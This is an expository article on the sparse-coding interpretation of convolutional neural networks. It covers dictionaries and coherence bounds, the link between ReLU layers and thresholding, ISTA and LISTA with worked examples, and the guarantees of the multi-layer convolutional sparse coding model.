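# Do the layers of trained convolutional networks act as sparse dictionaries?

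## Sparse codes, dictionaries and convolutional layers

Sparse coding describes data as a sum of a few patterns picked from a large collection. It comes from signal processing and statistics, where people use it to compress images, remove noise and fill in missing pixels. A convolutional neural network is a layered model, used mostly on images, in which each layer slides a set of small filters over its input and passes the results on. Training on examples sets the numbers in the filters.

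One line of theory treats the filters of each layer as a dictionary of patterns, and the layer's outputs as a sparse code that records which patterns are present and how strongly. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, by Papyan, Romano and colleagues, sets out this view for convolutional networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), presents a broader version, in which convolutional networks and other modern deep networks are optimisation algorithms written out with one step per layer. Both views are interpretations of a network's equations. Determining whether trained networks behave like sparse coders requires measurements, and specifying what to measure requires some definitions.

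### Atoms, dictionaries and codes

Take a square of 8 × 8 pixels cut from a photograph. Written as a column, it is a vector x of 64 brightness values. Now take 256 reference patches of the same size. Each reference patch is an atom, and the 256 of them, set side by side as columns, make up the dictionary D, a matrix with 64 rows and 256 columns. A code γ is a list of 256 weights, one per atom, and it rebuilds the patch if

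x = Dγ.

The code is sparse if nearly all the weights are zero. In Papyan and colleagues' example, three atoms are enough for the patch, so six numbers describe it, three to identify the atoms and three to give their weights. The positions of the non-zero weights are the support of the code. Sparsity matters because any 64 linearly independent atoms (none of them a combination of the others) can be combined to make every possible patch, including noise, so we learn nothing about photographs from a code with 64 non-zero weights.

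Dictionaries can have more atoms than pixels because different content suits different patterns. Sinusoids are good for steady harmonic signals, and wavelets, which are short localised ripples, are good for images with strong edges. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, point out that a signal containing both kinds of content needs both sets of atoms, which doubles the number of columns. Researchers first took atoms from known transforms like these and later turned mostly to learning them from data, an approach that Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, trace to Olshausen and Field in 1996.

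With the extra atoms, a signal no longer has a unique code. For example, if the atoms for a two-pixel image are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), all of length one, the signal (1, 1) has infinitely many codes. The code (1, 1, 0) rebuilds it from two atoms, (0, 0, 1.41) from one, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) from all three.

Sparse coding settles the choice by asking for the code with the fewest non-zeros:

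minimise ‖γ‖₀ subject to x = Dγ,

where ‖γ‖₀ is the count of non-zero entries. This is easy to state and, in general, hopeless to solve by brute force. For a signal made of 15 atoms out of 2,000 there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ possible supports. At a picosecond per check, the search would take several hundred million billion years. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case of it would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems that have resisted one.

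In practice people use a pursuit, which is any algorithm that finds a sparse code for a given signal and dictionary. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm that adds one atom at a time, always the one that most reduces the remaining error. Thresholding, an even cruder method, takes the inner product of the signal with every atom (Dᵀx) and sets the small results to zero.

Basis pursuit changes the problem instead. It replaces the count of non-zeros with the sum of their sizes:

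minimise ‖γ‖₁ subject to x = Dγ, where ‖γ‖₁ = |γ₁| + |γ₂| + …

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard linear programming software can solve it. The two-pixel case shows its tendency to give sparse answers. The sums for the three codes above are 2, 1.41 and 1.71, so minimizing the sum selects the one-atom code. Minimizing the sum of squares, the usual choice in least-squares fitting, would select the code that uses all three atoms. For noisy signals, basis pursuit relaxes the constraint and requires only that Dγ be within some distance ε of x.

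### When the sparsest code is unique

Classical theory shows that two equally sparse codes cannot rebuild the same patch if the dictionary's atoms are sufficiently different from one another. Without this guarantee, it would make little sense to ask which atoms a patch contains. The theory uses the mutual coherence μ to measure how different the atoms are. With every atom scaled to length one, μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 when all the atoms are orthogonal and 1 when two of them are identical up to sign.

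The central result, which Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, credits to Donoho and co-workers in papers of 2001 and 2003, is this: if a signal has a code with fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zeros, that code is the unique sparsest one. For μ = 0.1 the bound is ½(1 + 10) = 5.5, so a code with up to five non-zeros is safe. For μ = 0.5 it is ½(1 + 2) = 1.5, and the guarantee covers only signals that are multiples of a single atom. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that under the same condition basis pursuit finds this code exactly, and so does orthogonal matching pursuit. Noise makes things stricter. With a bounded error in the signal, the version that Papyan and colleagues state for basis pursuit requires fewer than ¼(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros, which at μ = 0.1 leaves room for two, and it gives a code close to the true one instead of an exact match.

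To prove uniqueness, suppose two different codes γ and γ′ rebuild the same signal. Then D(γ − γ′) = 0, so some combination of atoms sums to zero. Any p atoms are linearly independent if (p − 1)μ < 1, because each atom's overlaps with the others then add up to less than its overlap with itself. A combination that sums to zero must therefore involve at least 1 + 1/μ atoms. The two codes together must use at least that many, so if one uses fewer than half that number, the other must use more than half.

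The coherence bound is cautious because coherence depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. For p atoms in n dimensions, with p > n, coherence is at least √((p − n)/(n(p − 1))), the Welch bound. With 64 pixels and 256 atoms that is 0.108, so even the best possible dictionary of this size has a guarantee for codes of at most five atoms. Yet Lu notes that in a dictionary of random numbers, any n atoms are almost surely linearly independent, and then every code with fewer than (n + 1)/2 non-zeros is the unique sparsest. For the patch, that means up to 32 non-zeros. A code with more non-zeros than the coherence bound allows may therefore still be the unique sparsest. High coherence in a trained network removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that uniqueness fails.

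### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer takes an image, or a stack of image-like maps, and compares every small neighbourhood of it with the same set of filters. At each position, it computes the inner product of each filter with the values underneath, adds a number called the bias (one per filter), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. The activations for one filter, laid out by position, form a channel. A layer with 32 filters outputs 32 channels, and each filter in the next layer spans all 32.

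Many networks also shrink the feature maps. Pooling replaces each small block of positions with its maximum or average, while a layer with a stride computes its outputs only at regular intervals, such as every second position. Stride fits easily into the sparse coding account because it only removes some atoms. Max pooling fits less well because it isn't linear, and Papyan and colleagues consider only stride.

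Since sliding a filter and taking inner products is linear, a matrix can do it. Take a signal with four values X = (X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄) and one filter (a, b), and let the filter wrap around at the end. Write down a matrix W whose columns are the filter at each of its four positions:

(a, b, 0, 0), (0, a, b, 0), (0, 0, a, b), (b, 0, 0, a).

The product WᵀX then lists aX₁ + bX₂, aX₂ + bX₃, and so on, which is exactly what the sliding filter produces. A second filter adds four more columns. In general the matrix consists of one such block per filter, each a circulant matrix (every column a shifted copy of the one before), and Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, use this form to treat a convolutional layer as an ordinary layer with a restricted weight matrix. The whole layer is

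Z = ReLU(WᵀX + b).

Here the filters are in the columns of W, which gives W the shape of a dictionary and makes the comparison with sparse coding easier to see. Each column is an atom representing one filter at one position. For a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels and 32 filters, W has 784 rows and 25,088 columns, so there are 32 times as many atoms as pixels. Some texts put the filters in the rows instead and write WX.

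That figure overstates the match with the classical setting. Deeper layers also have many input channels, and a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels at the same resolution has a square W, with no more atoms than input dimensions. A convolutional dictionary also always contains shifted copies of each filter, which are nearly the same atom when the filter is smooth. For example, a normalized filter of three equal weights has an inner product of 2/3 with its copy shifted by one pixel, which raises μ to at least 2/3 and lowers the uniqueness bound to at most 1.25.

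### Analysis and synthesis

Multiplying a signal by Wᵀ, the transpose of a filter matrix W, measures how strongly each filter matches the signal at each position. A convolutional layer performs this operation, which is called analysis. Multiplying a code by W produces a signal by adding up weighted copies of the filters. This is synthesis, the operation described by the equation x = Dγ.

If the atoms are orthogonal and there are as many of them as pixels, DDᵀ is the identity, so the measurements Dᵀx are themselves the code, and multiplying them by D returns the signal. Mairal and colleagues show that in this case even finding the code with the fewest non-zeros becomes easy, because the best approximation with k atoms keeps the k largest measurements and drops the rest.

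This no longer holds with extra atoms. In the two-pixel example, the signal (1, 1) has inner products 1, 1 and 1.41 with the three atoms. All three are non-zero, although the signal has a code with only one non-zero entry. Multiplying each atom by its inner product and adding the results gives (2, 2), twice the original, because the atoms overlap and the sum includes the same content more than once.

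Each operation has its own notion of sparsity. *Frame-based Sparse Analysis and Synthesis Signal Representations and Parseval K-SVD* (2018) defines a signal as sparse in the synthesis model if it is a combination of at most k atoms, and in the analysis model if most of its measurements are zero. *Analysis-based sparse reconstruction with synthesis-based solvers* (2012) explains the difference geometrically: the synthesis model describes a signal by the few atoms that span it, while the analysis model describes it by the many atoms it is orthogonal to. The two models lead to equivalent reconstruction problems when there are no more atoms than dimensions, but not in general. One can always recast an analysis problem as a synthesis problem, though this may require an exponentially large dictionary, and the reverse isn't always possible.

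People confuse the synthesis and analysis models. The usual evidence for the synthesis model of images was that their wavelet transforms contain mostly small coefficients. *The Cosparse Analysis Model and Algorithms* (2011) argues that this observation supports the analysis model instead, because transform coefficients are measurements. The same objection applies to a network whose activation maps are full of zeros, since activations are also measurements. Strictly, they don't meet the analysis definition either, because a zero after a ReLU means only that the match fell below some level, not that the input was orthogonal to the filter.

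### Four claims

The statement that the layers of a convolutional network are sparse dictionaries can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A layer computes one step of a sparse coding algorithm. Thresholding multiplies a signal by Dᵀ and removes the small results. A layer multiplies by Wᵀ, adds a bias and removes the negative results. Comparing the formulas is enough to test this, and it says little about training, because a network with random filters has the same formula. Whether that one step gives a *good* code is another matter and does depend on the filters.

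2. Trained activations have few non-zeros. To find out, run images through the network and count. The share of non-zero outputs is the activation density, and the thing to watch is the baseline: if the values going into a ReLU are spread evenly around zero, half the outputs are zero without any learning at all.

3. The activations rebuild the layer's input through its own filters. This is the synthesis equation, and the only one of the four claims that makes W a dictionary in the full sense. Testing it means multiplying the activations by W and comparing the result with what went in. Training a network to label images does not directly reward a good match.

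4. The activations are themselves sparse mixtures of hidden features. Here the roles change. The activation vector is now the signal x, and the atoms are directions across many channels, possibly more of them than there are channels (researchers call this superposition). The dictionary is a new one, which somebody has to fit to recorded activations and then check against the network's behaviour. The layer's own filters don't come into it.

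The two-pixel example shows why these should not be confused with one another. In a layer built from its three atoms, each with a bias of −1, the input (1, 1) produces activations 0, 0 and 0.41. This is a proper thresholding step, and the result is sparse and selects the right atom. But multiplying that atom by 0.41 gives (0.29, 0.29), less than a third of the input. For the input (−1, −1), all three activations are zero. This code is as sparse as possible but reconstructs none of the input, although the diagonal atom with weight −1.41 would reconstruct it perfectly.

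Activation density can be high even when each activation vector contains only one hidden feature. Suppose a layer has two channels that are always active and always equal on some family of images. The activation density on those images is 100 per cent, but a dictionary containing the direction (0.71, 0.71) describes each activation vector with a single atom.

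## How one convolutional layer carries out one step of sparse coding

The claim that a convolutional layer computes one step of a sparse coding algorithm rests on short, correct algebra. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) builds a theory of convolutional networks on this match, which others had noticed earlier. How much we can learn about a network from the match depends on what the later steps of the algorithm would have changed.

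### From thresholding to ReLU

Soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount β from the size of each coefficient and sets to zero whatever falls below it. This solves a small optimisation problem. Take a single measurement z and look for a non-negative number γ that is close to z but also small:

minimise ½(γ − z)² + βγ subject to γ ≥ 0.

The derivative, γ − z + β, is zero at γ = z − β. If z − β is negative, the expression grows as γ increases from zero, so the best allowed value of γ is zero. The solution is therefore max(0, z − β), or ReLU(z − β).

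Applying this to every entry of Dᵀx gives the thresholding pursuit for non-negative codes, ReLU(Dᵀx − β). A convolutional layer computes ReLU(Wᵀx + b), which is the same formula with W as the dictionary and −b as the threshold. Sparse coding usually has one threshold for all atoms, while a layer has one bias per filter. Papyan and colleagues consider this a minor difference, since thresholding works equally well with a separate threshold for each entry. *Towards Understanding Residual and Dilated Dense Neural Networks via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2019) points out that a network learns its thresholds in training, whereas a person chooses the threshold in sparse coding.

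ReLU never outputs a negative number, whereas the coefficients of a code can have either sign. Doubling the dictionary gets round this. Write γ as γ₊ + γ₋, where γ₊ holds the positive entries and γ₋ the negative ones. Then

x = Dγ = Dγ₊ + (−D)(−γ₋),

so x has a non-negative code over the dictionary [D, −D], with exactly as many non-zeros as before. For the input (−1, −1) in the earlier two-pixel example, the layer returned only zeros. With the extra atom (−0.71, −0.71) it would return an activation of 0.41. *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS2P)* (2018) expresses the same fact as a formula for signed soft thresholding, ReLU(z − β) − ReLU(−z − β).

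Using both D and −D requires twice as many filters, and nothing in ordinary training makes a network learn the negative of each filter. The doubled dictionary also has a mutual coherence of 1, because d and −d are identical up to sign, so coherence bounds are useful only when computed on D alone.

### Orthogonal atoms make one step exact

For a whole signal with some noise in it, sparse coding usually takes this form:

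minimise ½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁ subject to γ ≥ 0.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and λ sets the price of large coefficients. Bowren (2021), in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, derived the convolutional layer from this problem by assuming that the atoms are orthogonal, an assumption Bowren first made by accident. To see why it helps, expand the error term:

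½‖x − Dγ‖² = ½‖x‖² − γᵀDᵀx + ½γᵀDᵀDγ.

The matrix DᵀD contains the inner products between atoms. If the atoms are orthogonal and have length one, DᵀD is the identity matrix, and the last term becomes half the sum of the squared coefficients. No term then involves two different atoms, so the problem splits into one problem per atom, each the same as the single-measurement problem above with z = dᵢᵀx. One thresholding step solves all of them exactly.

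Bowren's derivation also gives the bias a statistical meaning. It assumes that the image noise is Gaussian and that the coefficients follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The threshold for an atom is the noise variance divided by the average size of that atom's coefficient, so atoms whose coefficients are usually small get a high threshold. A bias close to zero implies coefficients that are hardly sparse.

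Orthogonality is a strong assumption, because a space of n dimensions can contain at most n orthogonal atoms and the dictionaries in sparse coding typically have more than n. It also has drawbacks in practice. When Bowren trained orthogonal dictionaries on 12 × 12 patches of natural images, many of the atoms looked like high-frequency noise, and the number of other atoms stopped growing at a little more than half the input dimension.

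If the atoms overlap, thresholding still gives an exact solution, but to a different problem. Papyan and colleagues write this problem with ½‖γ − Dᵀx‖² as the first term, so the solution is a sparse vector that is close to the measurements Dᵀx but need not rebuild x.

### What further iterations add

With overlapping atoms there is no general formula for the best code, and people compute it by iteration. The iterative soft thresholding algorithm (ISTA) alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and thresholding. In its non-negative version, each iteration is

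γᵗ⁺¹ = ReLU(γᵗ + (1/c)Dᵀ(x − Dγᵗ) − λ/c),

where 1/c is the step size. Start from γ⁰ = 0. Then Dγ⁰ is also zero, and the first iteration gives

γ¹ = (1/c) ReLU(Dᵀx − λ).

When c = 1, the first iteration computes the same output as the layer. Denil (2012) proved this in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* for a simple image encoder of the same form. Changing the step size only rescales the output, so λ, not the step size, determines which units are active after the first iteration.

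The later iterations work with x − Dγᵗ, the part of the signal that the current code has not yet rebuilt. Suppose two atoms overlap and one of them is already active. Subtracting its contribution removes the content the two have in common, so the other atom's measurement drops. Collecting the terms in γᵗ shows the size of this effect:

γᵗ⁺¹ = ReLU((1/c)Dᵀx + (I − (1/c)DᵀD)γᵗ − λ/c).

Each active atom lowers the input to every other atom by its coefficient times the inner product of the two atoms, divided by c. If the inner product is negative, it raises the input. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) calls I − (1/c)DᵀD the mutual inhibition matrix. Its example is two edge filters at nearly the same angle. An edge that matches the first filter produces a strong response in both, and a single layer cannot switch the second one off. Iteration can, which researchers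 call explaining away.

### A worked example with three atoms

In a small example, the atoms are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The signal is x = 2d₃ = (1.2, 1.6). The sparsest code is (0, 0, 2). The measurements Dᵀx are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0.

A layer with all biases at −1 outputs (0.2, 0.6, 1.0), so all three units are active even though the signal is made of one atom. With biases of −1.7, it outputs (0, 0, 0.3), which picks out the right atom but shrinks its coefficient from 2 to 0.3. The textbook remedy is to keep the selected atoms and refit their coefficients by least squares, which here returns exactly 2. Papyan and colleagues note that convolutional networks have no such step.

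ISTA does better, though slowly. With λ = 0.2 and c = 2 (the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD), the code develops as follows.

| Iteration | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| 42 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.72 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |

The first iteration activates every atom, and it takes another 45 iterations to remove the two that don't belong. The penalty causes the remaining gap between 1.8 and 2. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) describes the same process in general terms. The first iteration computes a code that isn't sparse, and later iterations make it sparse.

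For x = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1), the measurements are 1, 1 and 1.4, so d₃ has the strongest response even though it is the only atom not in the signal. A threshold of 1.2 keeps d₃ and drops the other two. Even with a separate bias for each filter, no single layer with these three filters selects the right atoms for both signals. Keeping d₁ and d₂ here requires thresholds below 1, but dropping them for the earlier signal requires thresholds of at least 1.2 and 1.6, respectively.

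ISTA also fails to return d₁ + d₂, converging instead to (0.125, 0, 1.125) with λ = 0.2. The signal is ambiguous because (1, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0, 1.25) both rebuild it exactly from two atoms, and the second code has the smaller coefficient sum. This dictionary has a coherence of 0.8, so the classical guarantee covers only signals made of one atom. A strong response from a filter can therefore mean that its pattern is present or that several overlapping patterns are.

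### Training a few iterations

Forty-six iterations is a lot of computation for three atoms. In learned ISTA, or LISTA, Gregor and LeCun fixed a small number of iterations, treated each as a layer of a network, and trained the matrices and thresholds so that the network predicts the optimal code. The two matrices in the ISTA formula, (1/c)Dᵀ and I − (1/c)DᵀD, no longer have to be computed from D.

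They tested it on 10 × 10 patches of photographs, with dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms. The numbers below are squared distances from the optimal code. The first row comes from an accelerated version of ISTA. Denil shows that its first iteration is the same as that of ordinary ISTA.

| Encoder | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One iteration with the dictionary's own atoms | 21 | 22 |
| One trained layer | 3.29 | 4.82 |
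| That layer plus 1 LISTA iteration | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| That layer plus 3 LISTA iterations | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| That layer plus 7 LISTA iterations | 0.52 | 1.62 |

Accelerated ISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA with 100 atoms, and 35 iterations with 400 atoms. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a review of methods that turn an iterative algorithm into a network, treats LISTA as the earliest of them.

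The first two rows matter most for convolutional networks, because both encoders have the form of a single layer (with signed thresholding in place of ReLU). Training reduced the error by a factor of four to six by moving the filters away from the atoms. Some of this gain may come from a change in scale, since ISTA uses a conservative step size. Still, a layer can predict sparse codes well without having the dictionary's atoms as its filters, so it may not be possible to read a network's dictionary directly from its weights.

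Later versions restore some of the link. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) partly couples the two matrices and shows that the network can then converge at a linear rate, meaning the error bound shrinks by a constant factor with each layer. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) keeps D itself as the filters and trains only the step sizes. The original LISTA has no guarantee for inputs unlike its training data. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) cites work on the conditions the weights must meet for the network to handle all sparse signals.

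Sparse codes can be far from optimal and still be useful for classifying images. Gregor and LeCun also encoded whole handwritten digits with 784 atoms and trained a simple classifier on the codes. A single thresholding step with the dictionary's own atoms gave codes at a squared distance of 2,143 from the optimal code, compared with 1.07 for one trained layer. The classifier's error was 6.74 per cent with the codes from the dictionary's own atoms, 2.65 per cent with those from the trained layer, and 2.15 per cent with fully converged codes.

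Denil found an even weaker connection between reconstruction and classification. He cut small colour photographs into 6 × 6 patches and encoded them over a dictionary of 1,600 atoms, using one or more iterations of several sparse coding algorithms. One-step codes gave the best classification and the worst reconstruction. The comparison somewhat favours one-step codes, because Denil tuned the settings for one step and kept them for longer runs. Still, it suggests that training a network only on labels is unlikely to make it compute a better sparse code than one step provides.

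### What the identity proves

The identity also holds for random filters, so it is not evidence of what training did or of whether photographs have sparse codes over a trained network's filters. Denil counts this as an advantage because the encoder needs no training and works with any dictionary.

The identity is also weak because it doesn't depend on DᵀD, the matrix that records how the atoms overlap and separates sparse coding from simple template matching. In the first iteration, DᵀD multiplies a code that is still zero, so it has no effect. A step of size 1 from zero would give the same output if the term ½γᵀDᵀDγ in the objective were replaced with ½γᵀQγ, for any symmetric matrix Q. The layer is therefore also the first step in solving infinitely many other optimisation problems, most of which have nothing to do with reconstructing x.

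Papyan and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who runs a convolutional network implicitly assumes that its inputs follow their sparse model, in which thresholding repeats over many layers. The algebra alone doesn't support this, because a layer computes the same function even for inputs that have no sparse code over its filters. One would also have to show that real inputs have such codes and that the activations come close to them. *Convolutional Neural Networks in View of Sparse Coding*, a set of slides from the same research group, describes the individual step more modestly, as a "crude approximation" of sparse coding.

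The identity is more useful for designing networks. If a layer performs one iteration of sparse coding, it is natural to try several, and some researchers have built networks that do this.

### Where real layers depart from the formula

Papyan and colleagues assume that every atom has length one, which trained filters generally do not. This is easy to correct. If a filter is s times a unit-length atom d, then

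ReLU(s·dᵀx + b) = s·ReLU(dᵀx + b/s).

For a filter of length s with bias b, the layer thresholds at −b/s and multiplies the result by s. The next layer's weights can absorb that factor, but one can't compare raw biases across filters of different lengths. A bias of −1 gives a threshold of 1 for a filter of length 1 and 0.25 for a filter of length 4.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean m from each channel, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number g and adds another, h. After training, all four are constants, so they merge into the layer. The filter w becomes (g/σ)w and, if the layer had no bias of its own, the new bias is h − gm/σ. The threshold is the negative of the new bias. During training, m and σ come from the current batch of images, so the threshold applied to one image depends on the other images in the batch.

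Positive biases are a problem for this interpretation. A unit with a bias of 0.5 has a threshold of −0.5, so it outputs 0.5 even when the input has no overlap with its filter. An input of all zeros therefore produces a nonzero code, although the sparsest code for it is all zeros. In the optimisation problem, λ becomes negative, so large coefficients are rewarded instead of penalised. Bowren accepts that the derivation fails in this case, because the ratio of a noise variance to an average coefficient can't be negative, and suggests training networks with biases prevented from being positive.

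Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, support the sparse coding view less than they seem to. They resemble the step in ISTA that adds the previous code γᵗ before thresholding, but Papyan and colleagues call the resemblance "reminiscent (though not exact)". Every ISTA iteration uses the original signal x and the same dictionary, once as D and once as Dᵀ. An ordinary residual network (one built from blocks with skip connections) has separate weights in each block and receives the image only at the start.

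Max pooling over a 2 × 2 block keeps the largest coefficient but discards which of the four positions it came from. A sparse code needs that information, because the four positions correspond to four different atoms in a convolutional dictionary. Papyan and colleagues leave pooling out partly because other researchers had replaced it with strides without losing accuracy. Another account, which treats a layer with pooling as a step of iterative *hard* thresholding, has been tested on trained networks.

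Some newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU outputs are small for very negative z but not exactly zero, so essentially every unit in the "code" is active. Choosing a different penalty can't make GELU a sparse coding step either. If γ minimises ½(γ − z)² plus any penalty that depends only on γ, then raising z can never lower γ, but GELU's output falls from about −0.004 to −0.17 as z rises from −3 to −0.75. Many activations in such a network may still be close to zero, but their number depends on the chosen cutoff.

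## What the multi-layer sparse model guarantees

A layer applies a thresholding step to any input, even one that has no sparse code over its filters, so proving anything about the result requires an assumption about the inputs. Papyan and colleagues assume that a signal has a sparse code over the first layer's filters, that this code has a sparse code over the second layer's filters, and so on to the last layer. They call this the multi-layer convolutional sparse coding model (ML-CSC). For signals that fit it, they prove that the codes are unique and that a network's forward pass (running an input through all the layers in order) comes close to them. Both results require a new way of counting non-zeros.

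### Counting non-zeros locally

The classical guarantees limit the total number of non-zeros in a code, and for convolutional dictionaries that limit is absurdly low. With m filters of length n, the coherence of the dictionary is at least

√((m − 1)/(m(2n − 1) − 1)).

In a later review, Papyan and colleagues calculate the bound for two filters of length 200. The coherence μ is at least 0.035, so the noisy bound for basis pursuit, ¼(1 + 1/μ), allows at most seven non-zeros in the entire code, regardless of the signal's length. Seven atoms of length 200 cover at most 1,400 samples, so a recording of a million samples would have to be silent nearly everywhere to meet the bound.

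The limit is too strict because it doesn't account for the distance between atoms. Atoms that are far apart share no samples, so they can't be confused with each other. An atom of length n can overlap a patch of n consecutive samples in 2n − 1 positions, from the one where only its last sample falls inside the patch to the one where only its first does. With m filters at each position, (2n − 1)m coefficients affect the patch, and this block of coefficients is called a stripe. For two filters of length 3, a stripe contains 5 × 2 = 10 coefficients. For 3 × 3 filters on an image, it covers 5 × 5 positions.

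If Γ is the code of a whole signal, its local count is

‖Γ‖₀,∞ = the largest number of non-zeros in any stripe of Γ.

The old bound becomes usable when non-zeros are counted per stripe. If every stripe of a code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros, no other code of the signal is as sparse locally, and both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find that code. In the example with two filters, the bound allows 14 non-zeros in each stripe of 798 coefficients, or about 35,000 in a recording of a million samples.

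The local count also settles an old problem in image processing. Many algorithms cut an image into overlapping patches and assume that each patch has a sparse code over one common dictionary, without a model of the whole images for which this holds. It holds for any image whose convolutional code has few non-zeros in every stripe.

The lowest coherence that two filters of this length could have is 0.035, and smooth filters have much higher coherence. For the earlier example filter with three equal weights, the bound allows only one non-zero per stripe, so active atoms can never overlap. Strides help because they remove the most similar shifted copies, which usually lowers the coherence, and because they shorten the stripes.

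### Codes of codes

For three layers, the model is

X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, Γ₂ = D₃Γ₃,

with a limit on the local count of each code. The vector Γ₁ has two roles. It is the sparse code of X over the first dictionary, and it is also a signal, with one channel per first-layer filter, that the second dictionary has to rebuild.

Suppose the first layer has a single filter, a short bump, and the second layer has the single filter (1, 0, 1). One non-zero in Γ₂ then produces two non-zeros in Γ₁, two positions apart, and these produce two bumps in X. We can describe X as the sum of two atoms from D₁ or as one larger pattern from the product D₁D₂. Papyan and colleagues call these larger patterns molecules. In their review, they compare these descriptions of a signal to describing a human body in terms of atoms, molecules, cells or tissues.

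Substituting each equation into the one before gives X = D₁D₂D₃Γ₃. Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* that the product D₁D₂D₃ is itself a convolutional dictionary with longer filters. Three layers with filters of length 3 give patterns of length 7, the same length as the input region that a third-layer unit can respond to. The multi-layer model is therefore an ordinary convolutional sparse model that also requires all the codes in between to be sparse, which is hard to achieve.

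### The forward pass as layered thresholding

Finding all the codes exactly is NP-hard, since it is already NP-hard for one layer. The crudest approximation is to threshold one layer at a time and treat each estimate as the signal for the next:

Γ̂₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β₁), Γ̂₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀΓ̂₁ − β₂), Γ̂₃ = ReLU(D₃ᵀΓ̂₂ − β₃).

The hats mark estimates. By the one-layer identity, this is exactly the forward pass of a three-layer network without pooling. The model adds a set of true codes to compare the activations with.

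Papyan and colleagues also extend the model to training. They define a learning problem of choosing the dictionaries and a simple classifier so that the classifier predicts labels well from the deepest code. If layered thresholding computes that code, the problem becomes the usual training of a convolutional network. To explain why accurate codes should matter for classification, they assume in their review that a linear classifier can predict the labels from the true codes. That assumption needs separate evidence. In Denil's experiments on image patches, the codes that gave the best classification gave the worst reconstruction.

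The first theorem concerns uniqueness. If

‖Γᵢ‖₀,∞ < ½(1 + 1/μ(Dᵢ)) for every layer i,

then no other set of codes within these limits produces the same signal. The proof goes through the layers in order. The one-layer result shows that X has only one such Γ₁. Now Γ₁ is a known signal, so the same result shows that it has only one such Γ₂, and so on.

The theorem guarantees uniqueness only for the true codes. The forward pass doesn't compute these codes, even when there is no noise, because soft thresholding shrinks the coefficients. Papyan and colleagues nevertheless take the theorem to mean that a network's activations are unique representations of its input.

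A second theorem bounds how far noise can move the solution of the deep coding problem, whatever algorithm finds it. The squared error in the solution grows by a factor of at most 4/(1 − (2k − 1)μ) per layer, where k is the local count. This limit is never less than 4. In *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Feng and Zhou (2024) remove the 4 from the bound when the noisy signal also has exact codes at every layer, and their proof covers dictionaries of any kind.

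### How close the forward pass comes

The condition under which thresholding picks the right atoms follows from a short worst-case calculation. Let |Γmin| and |Γmax| be the sizes of the smallest and largest non-zero coefficients in a layer's code, and let ε be the length of the noise vector in the noisiest patch. An atom that belongs in the code has an inner product with the signal of size at least

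|Γmin| − μ(k − 1)|Γmax| − ε,

which is its own coefficient minus the most that k − 1 overlapping atoms and the noise can take away. For an atom that doesn't belong, the inner product is at most

μk|Γmax| + ε.

Some threshold separates the two groups if the first number is larger than the second. Rearranged, this is the condition in the theorem:

k < ½(1 + (1/μ)·|Γmin|/|Γmax|) − (1/μ)·ε/|Γmax|.

If every layer meets this condition, with ε standing for the error that the previous layer passes on, then suitable thresholds exist for which the forward pass finds the exact support of every code. The error that a layer passes on, again measured in the worst patch, is at most

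√p · (ε + μ(k − 1)|Γmax| + β),

where p is the largest number of non-zeros in any patch of the code. A patch here means the block of coefficients that one filter of the next layer covers.

The number of non-zeros the condition allows depends strongly on the ratio |Γmin|/|Γmax|. With a coherence of 0.01 and no noise, it allows 50 non-zeros per stripe if all coefficients have the same size, five if the smallest is a tenth of the largest, and none if it is a hundredth. A faint texture next to a sharp edge can make thresholding select the wrong filters, because the edge's overlap with them can be stronger than the texture's response to the right one. In 2016 Papyan and colleagues suggested in a footnote that the ratio might matter less in practice than in a worst-case analysis. In their review, they call the sensitivity a true and known difficulty of thresholding.

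Noise also lowers the limit. With a coherence of 0.01 and a ratio of a tenth, the limit falls from five non-zeros to three when the noise is 2 per cent of the largest coefficient, and to zero when it is 5 per cent.

Even with a noiseless input, the error bound isn't zero, because the terms with μ and β remain. Hard thresholding, which keeps the surviving coefficients at full size, has the same bound without β. Papyan and colleagues therefore ask why practitioners use ReLU, and suggest that the jumps in hard thresholding might make training harder.

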